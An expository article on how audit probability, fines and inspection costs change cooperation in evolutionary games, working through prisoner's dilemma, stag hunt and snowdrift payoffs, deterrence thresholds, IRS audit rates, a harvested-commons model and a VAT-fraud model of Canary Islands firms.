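# How audit probability, inspection cost and punishment change cooperation in evolutionary games

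## Payoffs, populations and what it means for defection to dominate

Evolutionary game theory is the study of how behaviour spreads through a population when the success of each behaviour depends on what everyone else does. The biologists John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced it in the 1970s. They kept the payoffs of ordinary game theory but dropped the assumption that players reason their way to the best move. Each individual plays a strategy against others, and the strategies that earn more become more common. Much of the field concerns cooperation, and in particular why anyone follows a rule when people who ignore it seem to do better.

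Enforcement is one possible reason people cooperate. An authority inspects some people and punishes the rule-breakers it finds, which lowers the payoff from breaking the rules. How much this helps depends on the chance of inspection, the size of the punishment, what inspections cost the authority and the people inspected, and the game people were playing before inspections began.

### Four payoffs and five kinds of game

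Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Cooperating means following the rule or paying a share, and defecting means breaking the rule or keeping that share. Four payoffs describe the game. R is what each player gets when both cooperate, S is what a cooperator gets against a defector, T is what a defector gets against a cooperator, and P is what each gets when both defect. The letters come from "reward", "sucker's payoff", "temptation" and "punishment", although P does not involve fines.

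Suppose two farms share an irrigation channel, and each starts with an income of 2. A farmer who clears the stretch on their own land spends 1 and raises the neighbour's harvest by 2. If both clear, each ends with 2 − 1 + 2 = 3, so R = 3. If only one clears, that farmer ends with S = 1 and the neighbour with T = 4. If neither clears, P = 2. There are no inspections or fines. Leaving the weeds gives a farmer 1 more than clearing them, whatever the neighbour does, and this is what it means for defection to dominate cooperation. Yet both farmers would be better off if both cleared, with 3 each instead of 2.

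This is the prisoner's dilemma, with the ordering T > R > P > S. Small changes to the channel produce the other games.

In the snowdrift game (also known as chicken or hawk-dove) the ordering is T > R > S > P. Suppose one farmer can restore the water for both, which is worth 3 to each, and the job costs 2, or 1 each if they split it. Then T = 5, R = 4, S = 3 and P = 2. A farmer would prefer that the neighbour did the work, but would rather do it alone than go without water.

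In the stag hunt the ordering is R > T > P > S. Suppose clearing costs 2, and the full flow, worth 4 to each farm, comes only when both stretches are clear. If only one stretch is clear, the farm that did nothing gets a trickle worth 1, and the farm that did the work gets no benefit. Then R = 4, T = 3, P = 2 and S = 0, and each farm does best by doing whatever its neighbour does. The stag hunt is the best-known coordination game, meaning any game with R > T and P > S.

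In a harmony game, cooperation is the better choice against either action, so R > T and S > P. The original channel becomes a harmony game if clearing also adds 2 to the farmer's own harvest, which gives R = 5, T = 4, S = 3 and P = 2.

Finally, in some games mutual defection gives each player a higher payoff than mutual cooperation (P > R). If clearing costs a farmer 3 and brings the neighbour only 2, two farmers who both clear end with 1 each, but would have had 2 each if they had both stayed at home.

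Theorists disagree slightly about which of these games count as social dilemmas. Models of tax fraud have borrowed a definition from Allen and Nowak's *Games among relatives revisited*. Chica, Rand and Santos (2023) restate it in *The evolution and social cost of herding mentality promote cooperation*: a game is a social dilemma when R > P and at least one of T > R, P > S or T > S holds. The requirement R > P excludes the last kind of game on the list, since there is no dilemma if the players do better by defecting together. Each of the other three conditions gives a different reason to defect.

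The third condition, T > S, is weak because it requires only that a defector earn more than the cooperator it meets. *Analysis of Multilevel Replicator Dynamics for General Two-Strategy Social Dilemmas* (2019) describes the definition as relatively expansive and counts five orderings that satisfy it besides the prisoner's dilemma, the snowdrift game and the stag hunt. One of the five is R > T > S > P, the harmony game in the farm example above, where nobody has any reason to defect. Peña, Garcia and Handfield (2026) use a stricter definition in *Cooperation thrives when moral judgment matches moral conduct*. They require a stable outcome that differs from the one with the highest total payoff, which under their assumptions means that T > R or P > S. The stricter definition is more useful for studying enforcement, because a harmony game needs no inspectors. Both definitions include the prisoner's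 dilemma, the snowdrift game and the stag hunt, and both exclude games with P > R.

The term "no social dilemma" can mislead when P exceeds R, because the payoffs cover only the two players. *An Evolutionary Game Model for Understanding Fraud in Consumption Taxes* (Chica, Hernández and colleagues, 2021) models value added tax fraud, and in it P exceeds R once the evaded amount is large enough. Two firms that cheat together then gain more than two honest firms, but the payoff table leaves out the treasury's loss.

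### From payoffs to populations

Now replace the two farmers with a very large population in which people meet at random. Let x be the share of cooperators. A cooperator meets another cooperator with probability x and a defector with probability 1 − x, and so expects xR + (1 − x)S. A defector expects xT + (1 − x)P. Subtracting the first from the second gives the defector's advantage:

defector's advantage = x(T − R) + (1 − x)(P − S)

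The replicator equation turns this into change over time. Its rule is that a strategy's share grows in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the population average. The average payoff is x times the cooperators' payoff plus 1 − x times the defectors', so cooperators exceed it by 1 − x times the gap between the two payoffs. This gives

dx/dt = −x(1 − x) × (defector's advantage)

where dx/dt is the rate at which the share of cooperators changes. The factor x(1 − x) is never negative. It is zero when everyone already behaves alike, so a strategy that has died out cannot come back by itself, and it is largest when the population is evenly split. The direction of change depends only on the sign of the defector's advantage.

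In the first version of the channel, T − R = 1 and P − S = 1, so the defectors' advantage is 1 at every x. With 90% cooperators, the expected payoff is 2.8 for a cooperator and 3.8 for a defector. With 10% cooperators, the figures are 1.2 and 2.2. Under the equation, the population goes from 90% cooperators to 10% in about 4.4 units of time. Both payoffs fall during this change, and a defector in the second population earns less than a cooperator did in the first. Selection still favours defection, because it depends only on the difference between the two strategies' payoffs at the same moment.

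Payoffs need not represent offspring. *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics* (Traulsen and Hauert, 2008) distinguishes a genetic reading of the equation, in which successful types reproduce faster, from a cultural one, in which people copy those who do better. The cultural reading gives the same equation if people imitate a better-performing action with a probability proportional to the gain they expect from it. This reading is the natural one for taxpayers or farmers, who need only notice who is doing well.

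### Two signs, four outcomes

The defector's advantage is linear in x. It equals T − R at x = 1, where everyone cooperates, and P − S at x = 0, where everyone defects. If these two differences have the same sign, the advantage has that sign for every x, and if they have opposite signs, it crosses zero exactly once. The signs of T − R and P − S therefore determine where the population goes.

T − R is what a lone defector gains among cooperators, and P − S is what a lone cooperator loses among defectors. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) calls these two motives for defecting greed and fear, since people may defect to exploit a cooperator or because they expect the other player to defect. The prisoner's dilemma has both motives, the snowdrift game has only greed, and the stag hunt has only fear.

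| Game | Example (R, S, T, P) | T − R | P − S | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3, 1, 4, 2 | +1 | +1 | Defection takes over |
| Harmony game | 5, 3, 4, 2 | −1 | −1 | Cooperation takes over |
| Stag hunt | 4, 0, 3, 2 | −1 | +2 | Bistable |
| Snowdrift game | 4, 3, 5, 2 | +1 | −1 | Coexistence |
| Mutual defection pays more (P > R) | 1, −1, 4, 2 | +3 | +3 | Defection takes over |

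The bottom row has the same signs as the top one, so the population moves the same way. If everyone prefers a cooperating partner, so that R > S and T > P, then the condition P > R forces the ordering T > P > R > S, which makes both differences positive. But the spread of defection leaves everyone worse off in the prisoner's dilemma and better off in the bottom row.

Only the differences between payoffs matter here. Adding the same amount to all four payoffs, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, leaves the sign of every difference unchanged, so theorists often set R to 1 and P to 0 and sort the games by T and S alone. For the same reason, an enforcement charge that falls on everybody equally, whatever they do and whomever they meet, cannot make cooperation spread.

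### The interior point

When the two signs differ, the line crosses zero at a share of cooperators where both strategies pay the same. Call it x\*. Setting the defector's advantage to zero gives x\*(T − R) + (1 − x\*)(P − S) = 0, and solving for x\* gives

x\* = (P − S) / [(P − S) + (R − T)]

For the stag hunt in the table, P − S = 2 and R − T = 1, so x\* = 2/3. As a check, a cooperator's expected payoff at that share is 2/3 × 4 = 8/3, and a defector's is 2/3 × 3 + 1/3 × 2 = 8/3.

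The slope of the line determines what happens near x\*. In the stag hunt, the defector's advantage is positive below x\* and negative above it, so a population with more than two thirds cooperators moves to full cooperation and one with fewer moves to full defection. Both ends are stable, and x\* is the tipping point between them. The set of starting shares that lead to a given end is that end's basin of attraction. Here defection's basin covers two thirds of the possible starting shares and cooperation's covers one third, although everyone would be better off if all cooperated. Traulsen and Hauert call the strategy with the larger basin risk dominant. Cooperation is risk dominant when R + S > T + P, which is the same as x\* < 1/2.

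The tipping point can also move without either sign changing. If the lone cooperator's loss P − S falls from 2 to 1, x\* drops from two thirds to one half, and populations that start with a share of cooperators between those values now move toward full cooperation instead of full defection. So a policy may increase cooperation in a stag hunt without changing the type of game, provided that enough people already cooperate.

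In the snowdrift game the slope is reversed. Defectors do better than cooperators when cooperators are common and worse when they are rare, so the population settles into a stable mixture at x\* from either side. With the payoffs in the table, half the players cooperate and each player expects 3.5, less than the 4 they would get if everyone cooperated.

### Imitation in finite populations

Real populations are finite, and people sometimes copy the wrong person. Most computer models of enforcement therefore simulate individuals one by one, and the usual recipe is the Fermi rule, named after a formula in statistical physics. One player compares payoffs with another, chosen at random, and copies the other's strategy with probability

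1 / (1 + e^(−β × (other's payoff − own payoff)))

The number β is the intensity of selection. At β = 0 the player copies the other person with probability one half, whatever their payoffs. At very high β the player always copies someone who is doing better and never someone who is doing worse. The tax-fraud model of Chica and colleagues uses β = 0.5, so a player copies someone whose payoff is higher by 1 about 62% of the time. The herding model by Chica, Rand and Santos uses β = 5, which raises that figure to above 99%.

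Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco (2006), in *Stochastic Dynamics of Invasion and Fixation*, worked out how far such populations depart from the replicator equation. The rule reduces to that equation in a large population with weak selection, but in a small population luck also affects the outcome. They took a prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs of the first irrigation example in a population of 20. If 10 cooperate at the start and β = 0.01, their formula gives cooperators roughly an 11% chance of taking over completely, while the replicator equation gives them none. At β = 0.1 the chance is below one in a billion.

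Coexistence changes more in a finite population, because without random changes of strategy one strategy must eventually take over. Once the other disappears, nobody is left to copy it. For a snowdrift game among 20 players, Traulsen and colleagues found that cooperators took over about 15% of the time at β = 0.05 and about 2% at β = 0.1, and that the starting share hardly mattered between a quarter and three quarters. However, this can take so long that the mixture persists over any period of practical interest. Many simulations also let players occasionally switch strategy at random, about 1% of the time in the tax-fraud model, so neither strategy is lost for good. Random switching can also move a population from one end of a bistable game to the other, which makes a tipping point less final than the equation implies.

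The two signs still determine the direction of selection, and stronger selection or a larger population makes evolution follow that direction more reliably.

### Where enforcement enters

Taylor and Nowak (2007), in *Transforming the Dilemma*, treated mechanisms that favour cooperation as changes to the payoff matrix of the prisoner's dilemma, to which the replicator equation still applies. Enforcement can be modelled the same way. The prospect of a sanction lowers T, because an inspector may catch a lone defector, and P, because an inspector may catch one or both of two defectors. The size of each reduction depends on the chance of inspection in that case, and the two chances may differ.

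An authority turns a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt if it makes T − R negative but leaves P − S positive. Cooperation then survives where it is already common but cannot spread where it is rare. If the authority instead makes P − S negative but leaves T − R positive, the result is a snowdrift game, in which cooperators and defectors coexist. The authority must make both differences negative for cooperation to take over from any starting point that includes a few cooperators. The main question about any scheme of audits and fines is therefore which of the two differences it can make negative.

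## A constant chance of being caught

The simplest scheme of enforcement has two fixed numbers. An inspector checks each defector with probability a, however many defectors there are, and every defector the inspector checks loses a sum F. Suppose also that a defector who escapes always ends up ahead of a cooperator by the same gain, g. A defector then has a probability 1 − a of being g ahead and a probability a of being g − F ahead, so

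defector's advantage = (1 − a)g + a(g − F) = g − aF

Defection stops being the better choice when a exceeds g/F. In the first irrigation example, a farmer who leaves the weeds gains 1 whatever the neighbour does. If the district fines a farmer 5 when caught, the threshold is an inspection probability of 1/5. At 1/6, leaving the weeds still has an advantage of 1 − 5/6, or about 0.17, but at 1/4 the advantage is 1 − 5/4 = −0.25.

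The share of cooperators, x, does not appear in this formula. The expected fine lowers T and P by the same amount, so T − R and P − S both equal g − aF. Because they always have the same sign, there is no stable mixture and no tipping point. Below the threshold defection takes over from any starting mixture, and above it cooperation does, even if only a few people cooperate at first. Exactly at the threshold, neither strategy has an advantage, and the population changes only by chance.

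Cooperation spreads faster when the margin aF − g is larger. Under the replicator equation, a population needs about 4.4/(aF − g) units of time to go from 10% cooperators to 90%. That is 18 units if the district inspects 25% of channels and 88 if it inspects 21%. The inspections must continue even after everyone complies. If the district stops them because it no longer finds any weeds, the advantage of defecting returns to +1 and defection spreads again from the first farmer who tries it.

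### When the gain depends on others

In many games g depends on what the other player does, and a constant expected fine then has a gentler effect. It lowers the defector's advantage by aF at every share of cooperators. In the stag hunt of the previous section, an expected fine of 1 lowers the tipping point from two thirds cooperators to one third. In the snowdrift game, an expected fine of 0.5 raises the stable share of cooperators from a half to three quarters.

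For cooperation to win from any starting point, aF must exceed the larger of T − R and P − S. That threshold is 2 in the stag hunt and 1 in the snowdrift game. The all-or-nothing result is the special case in which T − R equals P − S.

### The economics of crime

The threshold comes from economics. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968, treated offending as an ordinary choice under uncertainty. People break a law when they expect more utility from doing so than from using their time and resources in another way. In the notation used here, the expected utility of an offence is

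a·U(Y − F) + (1 − a)·U(Y)

where Y is the offender's income if the offence succeeds and U converts income into utility. If U is a straight line, this comes to Y − aF. An honest person has Y − g, and the difference between the two is g − aF again.

Michael Allingham and Agnar Sandmo applied the same reasoning to income tax in 1972. Their taxpayer chooses how much income to declare and pays tax on it at a rate t. An audited taxpayer pays a higher rate, π, on any undeclared income. Each hidden euro saves t for certain and costs π with probability a, so hiding some income pays whenever a is below t/π, which is g/F for a single euro.

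Risk aversion does not change this condition, because even a cautious person accepts a gamble with favourable odds if it is small enough to barely alter their income. It does limit how much the taxpayer hides. In an evolutionary game with two strategies, however, a defector hides a fixed sum, so a cautious player may refuse the gamble even at favourable odds.

Deriving the simple threshold g/F from expected utility requires three assumptions: people know a, they respond only to the product aF, and only money is at stake. Becker required none of them. He wrote that his approach does not assume perfect knowledge, counted "psychic" income as part of Y, and treated indifference to risk as one case among several. Evidence against these assumptions therefore counts against the simple threshold more than against Becker's theory.

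### Two thirds against a third of one percent

For tax evasion, the threshold depends heavily on whether the penalty includes the tax owed. Suppose a firm evades a sum s and, if it fails an audit, must pay 1.5 times that sum, made up of the tax owed and a penalty of half that amount. Then g = s and F = 1.5s, so the threshold is 1/1.5, or two thirds, regardless of how much the firm evades. If the firm instead had to pay a penalty of 1.5s on top of the tax owed, F would be 2.5s and the threshold 40%. US law sets the penalty at 20% of the unpaid tax for negligence and 75% for fraud, in addition to the tax itself, which would give thresholds of 83% and 57%.

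Actual audit rates are far below this. By the end of September 2025, the IRS, the US tax agency, had examined 0.36% of individual returns and 0.57% of corporation returns for tax years 2015 through 2023. These figures come from the agency's Data Book, released in June 2026 (IRS, 2026), as reported by Big Ideas for Small Business, a website for small firms.

Counting new audits gives an even lower rate, about one for every 530 individual returns. Taxgirl (2026), a tax news site, reports that the agency started about 307,000 audits of individuals in fiscal year 2025, down from about 387,000 the year before. *IRS highlights achievements in 2025 Data Book report* (WICPA, 2026), a notice from Wisconsin's institute of accountants, reports that the agency processed almost 162.8 million individual returns in 2025.

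A person who evades $1,000 and would pay $1,500 if audited breaks even at an audit probability of two thirds, which is about 185 times the rate of 0.36%. At 0.36%, this person's expected gain is $994.60. To deter them by raising the fine alone, the state would have to charge about 278 times the evaded sum. Audits that look back over earlier years would help only a little, since ten independent 0.36% chances give about a 3.5% chance of at least one audit.

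An average audit rate also hides differences between taxpayers. Hood (2026) reports in *IRS tax audits hit the richest — and the poorest* that the IRS audits people at the top and bottom of the income scale most and middle-income earners least. The audit probability a therefore differs by income group and is furthest below the threshold for middle-income earners.

If the three assumptions held, nearly everyone who could cheat would do so. In Allingham and Sandmo's model, a taxpayer who faces these odds, with an income of 100 and a tax rate of 30%, does best to declare nothing if their utility is the logarithm of income, a common way to model a moderately cautious person. Declaring nothing leaves them with 100 with a probability of 99.64% and 55 otherwise, while an honest taxpayer is certain to keep 70. The taxpayer would declare some income only if their relative risk aversion were above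 10, compared with 1 for logarithmic utility.

People comply more than the standard model predicts. *A Survey of Experiments on Tax Compliance*, by Fonseca and Myles, reports this as a major criticism of the model, and Chica and colleagues make the same criticism of Allingham and Sandmo's version. Part of the explanation is that tax authorities can discover a false return without an audit. Employers and banks report wages and interest to the IRS, which compares the reports with tax returns. For income of that kind a is high, so the model can explain honest reporting. But often nobody else reports the income of self-employed people and cash businesses, and many of them also pay.

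### What people believe about audits

Taxpayers rarely know the audit rate. Chica and colleagues note that people estimate it themselves, and cite models in which their estimates are well above the true rate. In the formula, a then becomes the perceived probability, and an authority can deter evasion by changing beliefs without carrying out more audits. Misperception would have to be enormous to fully explain compliance, though. Someone who overestimates the audit rate tenfold would put it at 3.6%, still far short of two thirds.

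In the evolutionary version, nobody needs to know the audit probability a, because people copy those who do better and fines are already part of the payoffs. But the replicator equation uses average payoffs, and a person deciding whom to copy may know only what happened to a few others. With an audit rate of 0.36%, someone who knows 20 evaders has a 93% chance of seeing none of them audited in a given year.

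Suppose people follow the Fermi rule from the previous section, and each compares the payoff they actually received with that of one other person. If selection is very strong, people copy anyone who did better, by however small a margin. A cooperator who meets an uncaught defector switches to defection, and a caught defector who meets a cooperator switches to cooperation. These two flows balance at a threshold where half of all defectors are caught. Below it, defection spreads however large the fine, because a fine far larger than the gain from defecting makes no more people switch than one slightly larger.

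Weaker selection reduces this effect but does not remove it. With β = 0.5, a gain of 1 and a fine of 100, the threshold is about 20%, while g/F is 1%. The effect does not arise in the model of Chica and colleagues, which includes the expected fine in every payoff.

### Certainty and severity

If only the product aF matters, a one-in-two chance of losing 20 deters as well as a one-in-ten chance of losing 100. For a person who has 100 if honest and 110 after breaking the rule undetected, both schemes have an expected fine of 10, equal to the gain. The table gives the certain income that each kind of person would find as good as breaking the rule. A figure below 100 means the person stays honest.

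| Attitude to risk | Utility of income w | Chance 1/2, fine 20 | Chance 1/10, fine 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | w | 100 | 100 |
| Averse | √w | 99.7 | 95.2 |
| Seeking | w² | 100.5 | 104.4 |

Rare, heavy fines deter cautious people more, and gamblers less, than frequent, light fines with the same expected fine. Judges commonly believe that the certainty of punishment matters more than its severity, and in Becker's theory this is true only if offenders like risk. He cited estimates for seven kinds of felony in US states in which the probability of conviction usually had a larger effect than the punishment, and he concluded that these offenders did like risk. The same estimates could have other explanations if offenders do not maximise expected utility. Offenders might know more about how often the police catch people than about the sentences courts hand down. People who copy their neighbours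 would also respond more to the probability of conviction than to the punishment, even with no taste for risk.

Tax evaders may respond to punishment differently from felons. Fonseca and Myles describe an early experiment in which 15 students declared more income when fines were rare and heavy than when they were frequent and lighter, with the same product of probability and size. However, the effect of the fine was not statistically significant.

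Becker's theory also implies that if offenders are neutral or averse to risk, the cheapest policy is to cut a almost to zero and raise F to match, because catching people takes police, courts and auditors, while a fine mostly moves money from one person to another. Wealth limits F, since nobody can pay more than they have. Polinsky and Shavell note in *Optimal use of fines and imprisonment* that the optimal fine for risk-neutral people equals their entire wealth. The lowest audit rate that still deters them is then g divided by that wealth. Deterring someone who can gain a twentieth of their wealth takes a one-in-twenty chance of an audit, and deterring someone with few assets and a large opportunity to cheat may take a far higher one.

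People may also misjudge the odds even when they know them. In rank-dependent utility models, people weight each outcome by both its probability and its rank from worst to best, so they can give a small chance of the worst outcome more weight than they would under expected utility. Eide, von Simson and Strøm (2011), in *Rank-Dependent Utility, Tax Evasion, and Labor Supply*, found that such a model performed better than expected utility on Norwegian survey data. They also found that social norms help to explain who cheats.

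### Motives other than money

Suppose an honest reputation, or a clear conscience, is worth v to a cooperator. The defector's advantage becomes g − v − aF, and the threshold audit probability falls to (g − v)/F. In the tax case, evading a sum s is worthwhile only if s(1 − 1.5a) exceeds v. At an audit rate of 0.36%, 1 − 1.5a is 0.995, so audits hardly matter and v explains almost all of the compliance. If v is fixed for each person, people will declare small sums honestly and hide large ones.

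If v were the same for everyone, the result would still be all-or-nothing. In a real population, some people care a great deal about their honesty and others not at all, so some pay while others evade. Raising the audit rate then persuades only those who were nearly indifferent between paying and evading, so compliance rises gradually.

The result changes more if v depends on how many others cooperate. Chica and colleagues cite evidence that taxpayers influence one another, and evading is presumably more shameful where few people do it. If the shame is vx, the defector's advantage is g − vx − aF, which is positive below x\* = (g − aF)/v and negative above it. With g = 1 and v = 1.5, the tipping point is 67% cooperators without audits and 50% with an expected fine of 0.25. Two countries with identical audits and fines could end up at opposite extremes because one began with more honest taxpayers.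 Since enforcement is constant here, the bistability comes entirely from the norm.

### A commons that runs out while everyone obeys

The gain from defecting can also depend on the state of a shared resource. Chen and Szolnoki (2018), in *Punishment and inspection for governing the commons in a feedback-evolving game*, studied a population that harvests a renewable resource, such as fish or timber. Each person's legal quota is *by*, where *y* is the remaining stock as a fraction of its maximum and *b* is the quota at full stock. Cooperators take their quota, and defectors take 1 + *q* times as much. A defector therefore gains an extra *qby*, which is large when the resource is plentiful and almost nothing when it is nearly gone. Inspectors detect a defector with probability *a* and impose a fixed fine *F*.

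Two equations describe the model. Apart from some renamed symbols, they are

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(aF − qby)

dy/dt = ry(1 − y) − hy[1 + q(1 − x)]

The first is the replicator equation with g = qby. In the second, the resource regrows at a rate set by r, and regrowth is slow both when little is left and when the stock is near its maximum. The harvest rate h is the fraction of the stock that the population removes per unit of time if everyone obeys. It equals b times the number of people, divided by the maximum stock.

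If everyone cooperates and r is greater than h, regrowth balances the harvest at y = 1 − h/r. At that stock a lone defector would gain qb(1 − h/r), so full cooperation is stable when

aF > qb(1 − h/r)

This is the g/F threshold again, with the gain evaluated at the stock that honest users leave behind. Chen and Szolnoki's examples all have b = q = h = 0.5. Their formulas give these outcomes:

| Regrowth rate r | Expected fine aF | Share of cooperators | Stock left |
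|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.25 | 100% | 0% |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 100% | 17% |
| 0.6 | 0.025 | 84% | 10% |
| 0.6 | 0.001 | 61% | 0.4% |
| 1.0 | 0.25 | 100% | 50% |
| 1.0 | 0.1 | 60% | 40% |
| 1.0 | 0.05 | 0% | 25% |

Several rows have a stable mixture even though enforcement is constant. As defectors increase, they deplete the stock, which reduces each one's gain from overharvesting while the fine stays the same. Eventually defectors earn less than cooperators, and the share of cooperators recovers. This depends on the fine being fixed. If F were a multiple m of the excess harvest, as tax penalties are a multiple of the evaded sum, the defector's advantage would be qby(1 − am). Its sign would not depend on the stock, so the population would again become all cooperators if a > 1/m and all defectors if a < 1/m.

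In the first row, everyone obeys and the resource still disappears. The regrowth rate (0.3) is below the legal harvest rate (0.5), so even honest users take more than grows back at every level of the stock. As the stock approaches zero, the gain from cheating does too, so any positive expected fine is enough to make everyone cooperate. Tougher inspection cannot help, because everyone already follows the quota and the quota is too high.

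Chen and Szolnoki conclude that users must consider the regrowth rate as well as the current stock. In their slow-growing example, cutting b from 0.5 to 0.15 would lower the harvest rate to 0.15, and the stock would settle at half its maximum. The expected fine needed to deter all cheating would then be 0.0375, less than a sixth of the 0.25 that failed to save the resource under the larger quota.

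## The cost of being inspected, in a game of tax fraud

In the models so far, enforcement has placed no burden on honest people. In practice, an audit takes staff time and paperwork even when a firm's books are perfect, and one firm's fraud can lead to an audit of another. Chica and colleagues included both facts in their model of value added tax (VAT) fraud. The cost of being inspected, K, gives a firm a reason to be honest only when its trading partners are honest.

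### Two reports of every sale

Firms collect value-added tax (VAT) at each step between production and the final customer. A firm charges the tax on what it sells, deducts the tax it paid on what it bought, and sends the difference to the state. Suppose a wholesaler sells goods to a shop and the tax on the sale is 10. The wholesaler owes 10 and the shop deducts 10. The wholesaler can evade 5 in tax by declaring only half of the sale, and the shop can evade 5 by declaring one and a half times what it bought.

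Tax authorities normally require both firms in any transaction above a certain size to declare it and name the other party, so that the authorities can compare the two reports. If one firm lies, the reports differ by 5, and if both lie, they differ by 10. A mismatch may lead to an audit, which in the model covers both firms.

Let e be the sum that each defector evades. An audited defector pays f times e, so the sanction F of the previous section is now fe. Every audited firm also pays K, whether or not it cheated. A firm that declares correctly gets a reward s, the value of its good reputation. (The previous section wrote v for this kind of reward and used s for the evaded sum.) The chance of an audit is a1 when one of the two firms defects and a2 when both do. If both are honest, the reports match and no audit follows. The payoffs are

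R = s

S = s − a1K

T = e(1 − a1f) − a1K

P = e(1 − a2f) − a2K

A defector in this game takes money from the treasury and harms its partner only through the audit.

### Where K cancels

Take the constant case, a1 = a2 = a. The two differences that decide the outcome are then

T − R = e(1 − af) − s − aK

P − S = e(1 − af) − s

The inspection cost K appears only in T − R. If a firm's partner is honest, cheating creates a mismatch and adds an expected cost of aK. If the partner cheats, there is a mismatch whatever the firm does, so the firm faces the same expected inspection cost either way and K does not affect its choice.

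With x as the share of cooperators, the two differences combine into

defector's advantage = e(1 − af) − s − xaK

The last term has the same form as the shame vx in the previous section and makes the game bistable in the same way, although no firm in this game cares about norms. If K were zero, a firm's payoff would not depend on its partner, so R would equal S, T would equal P, and each firm would compare e(1 − af) with s.

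As long as af is below 1, the evaded sum decides which game the firms play:

- When e is below s/(1 − af), both differences are negative. This is a harmony game, and cooperation takes over.
- When e lies between s/(1 − af) and (s + aK)/(1 − af), T − R is negative and P − S is positive. This is a stag hunt, and the outcome depends on the starting share of cooperators.
- When e is larger still, both differences are positive and defection takes over.

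If af is 1 or more, cheating loses money on average even before counting K, and cooperation wins for any e. For f = 1.5, this means a must be at least two-thirds, the threshold from the previous section.

Chica and colleagues usually set s and K to 1, f to 1.5 and a to 0.5. Then 1 − af is 0.25, and the boundaries lie at 4 and 6. One example from each range:

| Evaded sum e | R | S | T and P | T − R | P − S | Outcome |
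|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.75 | −0.25 | Cooperation takes over |
| 5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | −0.25 | +0.25 | Bistable, tipping point at 50% cooperators |
| 8 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | +0.5 | +1 | Defection takes over |

The middle row shows the wholesaler and the shop, who can each save 5. T equals P in every row because a defector faces the same audit probability whatever its partner does. A prisoner's dilemma needs T above R and P below R, so a constant audit probability never produces one here. When defection dominates, both T and P exceed R.

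These payoffs leave out the treasury's expected loss, which equals the defector's expected gain from the tax itself, e(1 − af). Evasion therefore only transfers money from the treasury to the firm, and when every firm cheats, the economy loses s + aK per firm, where s is the value of its good reputation and aK is its expected cost of being audited.

### Raising K

Raising K, the cost of being inspected, would raise the upper boundary of the stag hunt, (s + aK)/(1 − af), but not the lower one. With the standard values, the stag hunt runs from 4 to 6. Setting K = 2 extends it to 8, and K = 0 removes it. The harmony game ends at 4 in each case, so raising K never makes cooperation dominant where it was not before.

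It does lower the tipping point, which is

x\* = [e(1 − af) − s] / (aK)

For e = 8, the tipping point x\* is 2/K. If K is below 2, defection dominates. The tipping point is 50% cooperators at K = 4 and 10% at K = 20. However large K becomes, x\* stays above zero, so a population of defectors remains stable.

A large K costs firms a lot if cooperation fails. With e = 8 and K = 20, each firm in a population of defectors would earn −8, gaining 2 from evasion and losing 10 to audits. A lone honest firm would earn −9, so no firm would switch to honesty.

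The authority could do better by inspecting only the firm that lied, if it could identify that firm without a full audit. Honest firms with dishonest partners would no longer bear K, so a cooperator would get s from any partner, and P − S would fall by aK to equal T − R. With the standard values and the same K, cooperation would be dominant for any e up to 6, instead of 4, and the whole stag hunt region would become a harmony game.

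### Firms in the Canary Islands

Chica and colleagues took much of the model's input from VAT declarations that firms in Spain's Canary Islands made in 2002. The declarations covered transactions above 3,005.06 euros, or 500,000 pesetas. The researchers merged the sellers' and buyers' reports and kept only the transactions that both sides had declared but reported differently. That left 32,886 firms and 197,791 transactions.

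The records contain a few very large transactions and many small ones. Chica and colleagues simplified these into two sizes, treating 2% of transactions as large because about 2% of firms in the islands had more than 20 employees. The average transaction in the top 2% was about 45.76 times the average of the rest, so they set the tax due at 10 for a small transaction and 457.59 for a large one.

Every defector evades the same share α of the tax due, so e is 10α or 457.59α. To estimate a realistic range for α, the gap between the seller's and buyer's reports of each sale was divided by their sum, using only sales where the seller had declared less than the buyer. The result was almost zero for around 75% of these sales and below 0.5 for 99.06%, so shares from 0 to 0.5 were treated as realistic.

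The audit probability of 0.5 isn't directly comparable to the IRS's 0.36%, because 0.5 is the chance of an audit that firms in the model expect once their reports disagree. An authority that compares reports by computer could follow up many mismatches while auditing few firms overall. If firms expected an audit after only 0.36% of mismatches, the game would be a stag hunt for evaded sums from 1.005 to 1.009. Cooperation would survive only where cheating was worth about as much as a good reputation or less, and K would hardly matter.

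Chica and colleagues set both s and K to 1, but the tax data did not determine either value. The results depend on these values as much as on the data. Setting s to 1 means that an honest reputation is worth a tenth of the tax on a small transaction. If it were worth a fifth, firms would resist temptations twice as large.

### Why cooperation stops at a fifth

In the simulations, each firm averages its payoffs over its trading partners and compares the average with that of one other firm, using the Fermi rule with β = 0.5. Each run lasts 1,000 steps, and the published figures are averages over the last quarter of each of 50 runs. Chica and colleagues found that a well-mixed population, in which any firm may trade with any other, cooperated only when the evaded share was 0.2 or less. Above that, cooperation almost disappeared.

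The payoffs explain roughly why. Firms in this population play two different games, one for small deals and one for large. Amaral, Wardil and da Silva (2015), in *Cooperation in two-dimensional mixed-games*, showed that a random mix of games gives the same result as their average if two conditions hold. The players' strategies must be independent of which game they happen to play, and the rate at which players switch must be linear in the payoffs. In a well-mixed population every firm faces the same mix of deals, and at β = 0.5 the Fermi rule is close to linear for the small payoff differences that matter here. So one can work with the average tax due per transaction:

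0.98 × 10 + 0.02 × 457.59 = 18.95

The average evaded sum is 18.95α. Below α = 0.21, where this sum reaches 4, the game is a harmony game and cooperation wins from any starting point that includes a few cooperators. Between α = 0.21 and α = 0.32, cooperation wins only if the initial share of cooperators is large enough. At α = 0.32 the sum reaches 6 and defection becomes dominant.

The calculation from the average game is less exact just above α = 0.21, where it predicts only roughly when cooperation collapses. From an even split between cooperators and defectors, the replicator equation predicts cooperation up to an average evaded sum of 5, or α = 0.26, but in the simulations cooperation collapsed at a slightly lower α.

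The 2% of transactions that are large carry 48% of the tax due, which lowers the α at which the harmony game ends. If all transactions were small, e would be 10α and the harmony game would last until α = 0.4. For a large transaction alone, e passes 6 at α = 0.013, so defection is profitable for almost any evaded share worth considering.

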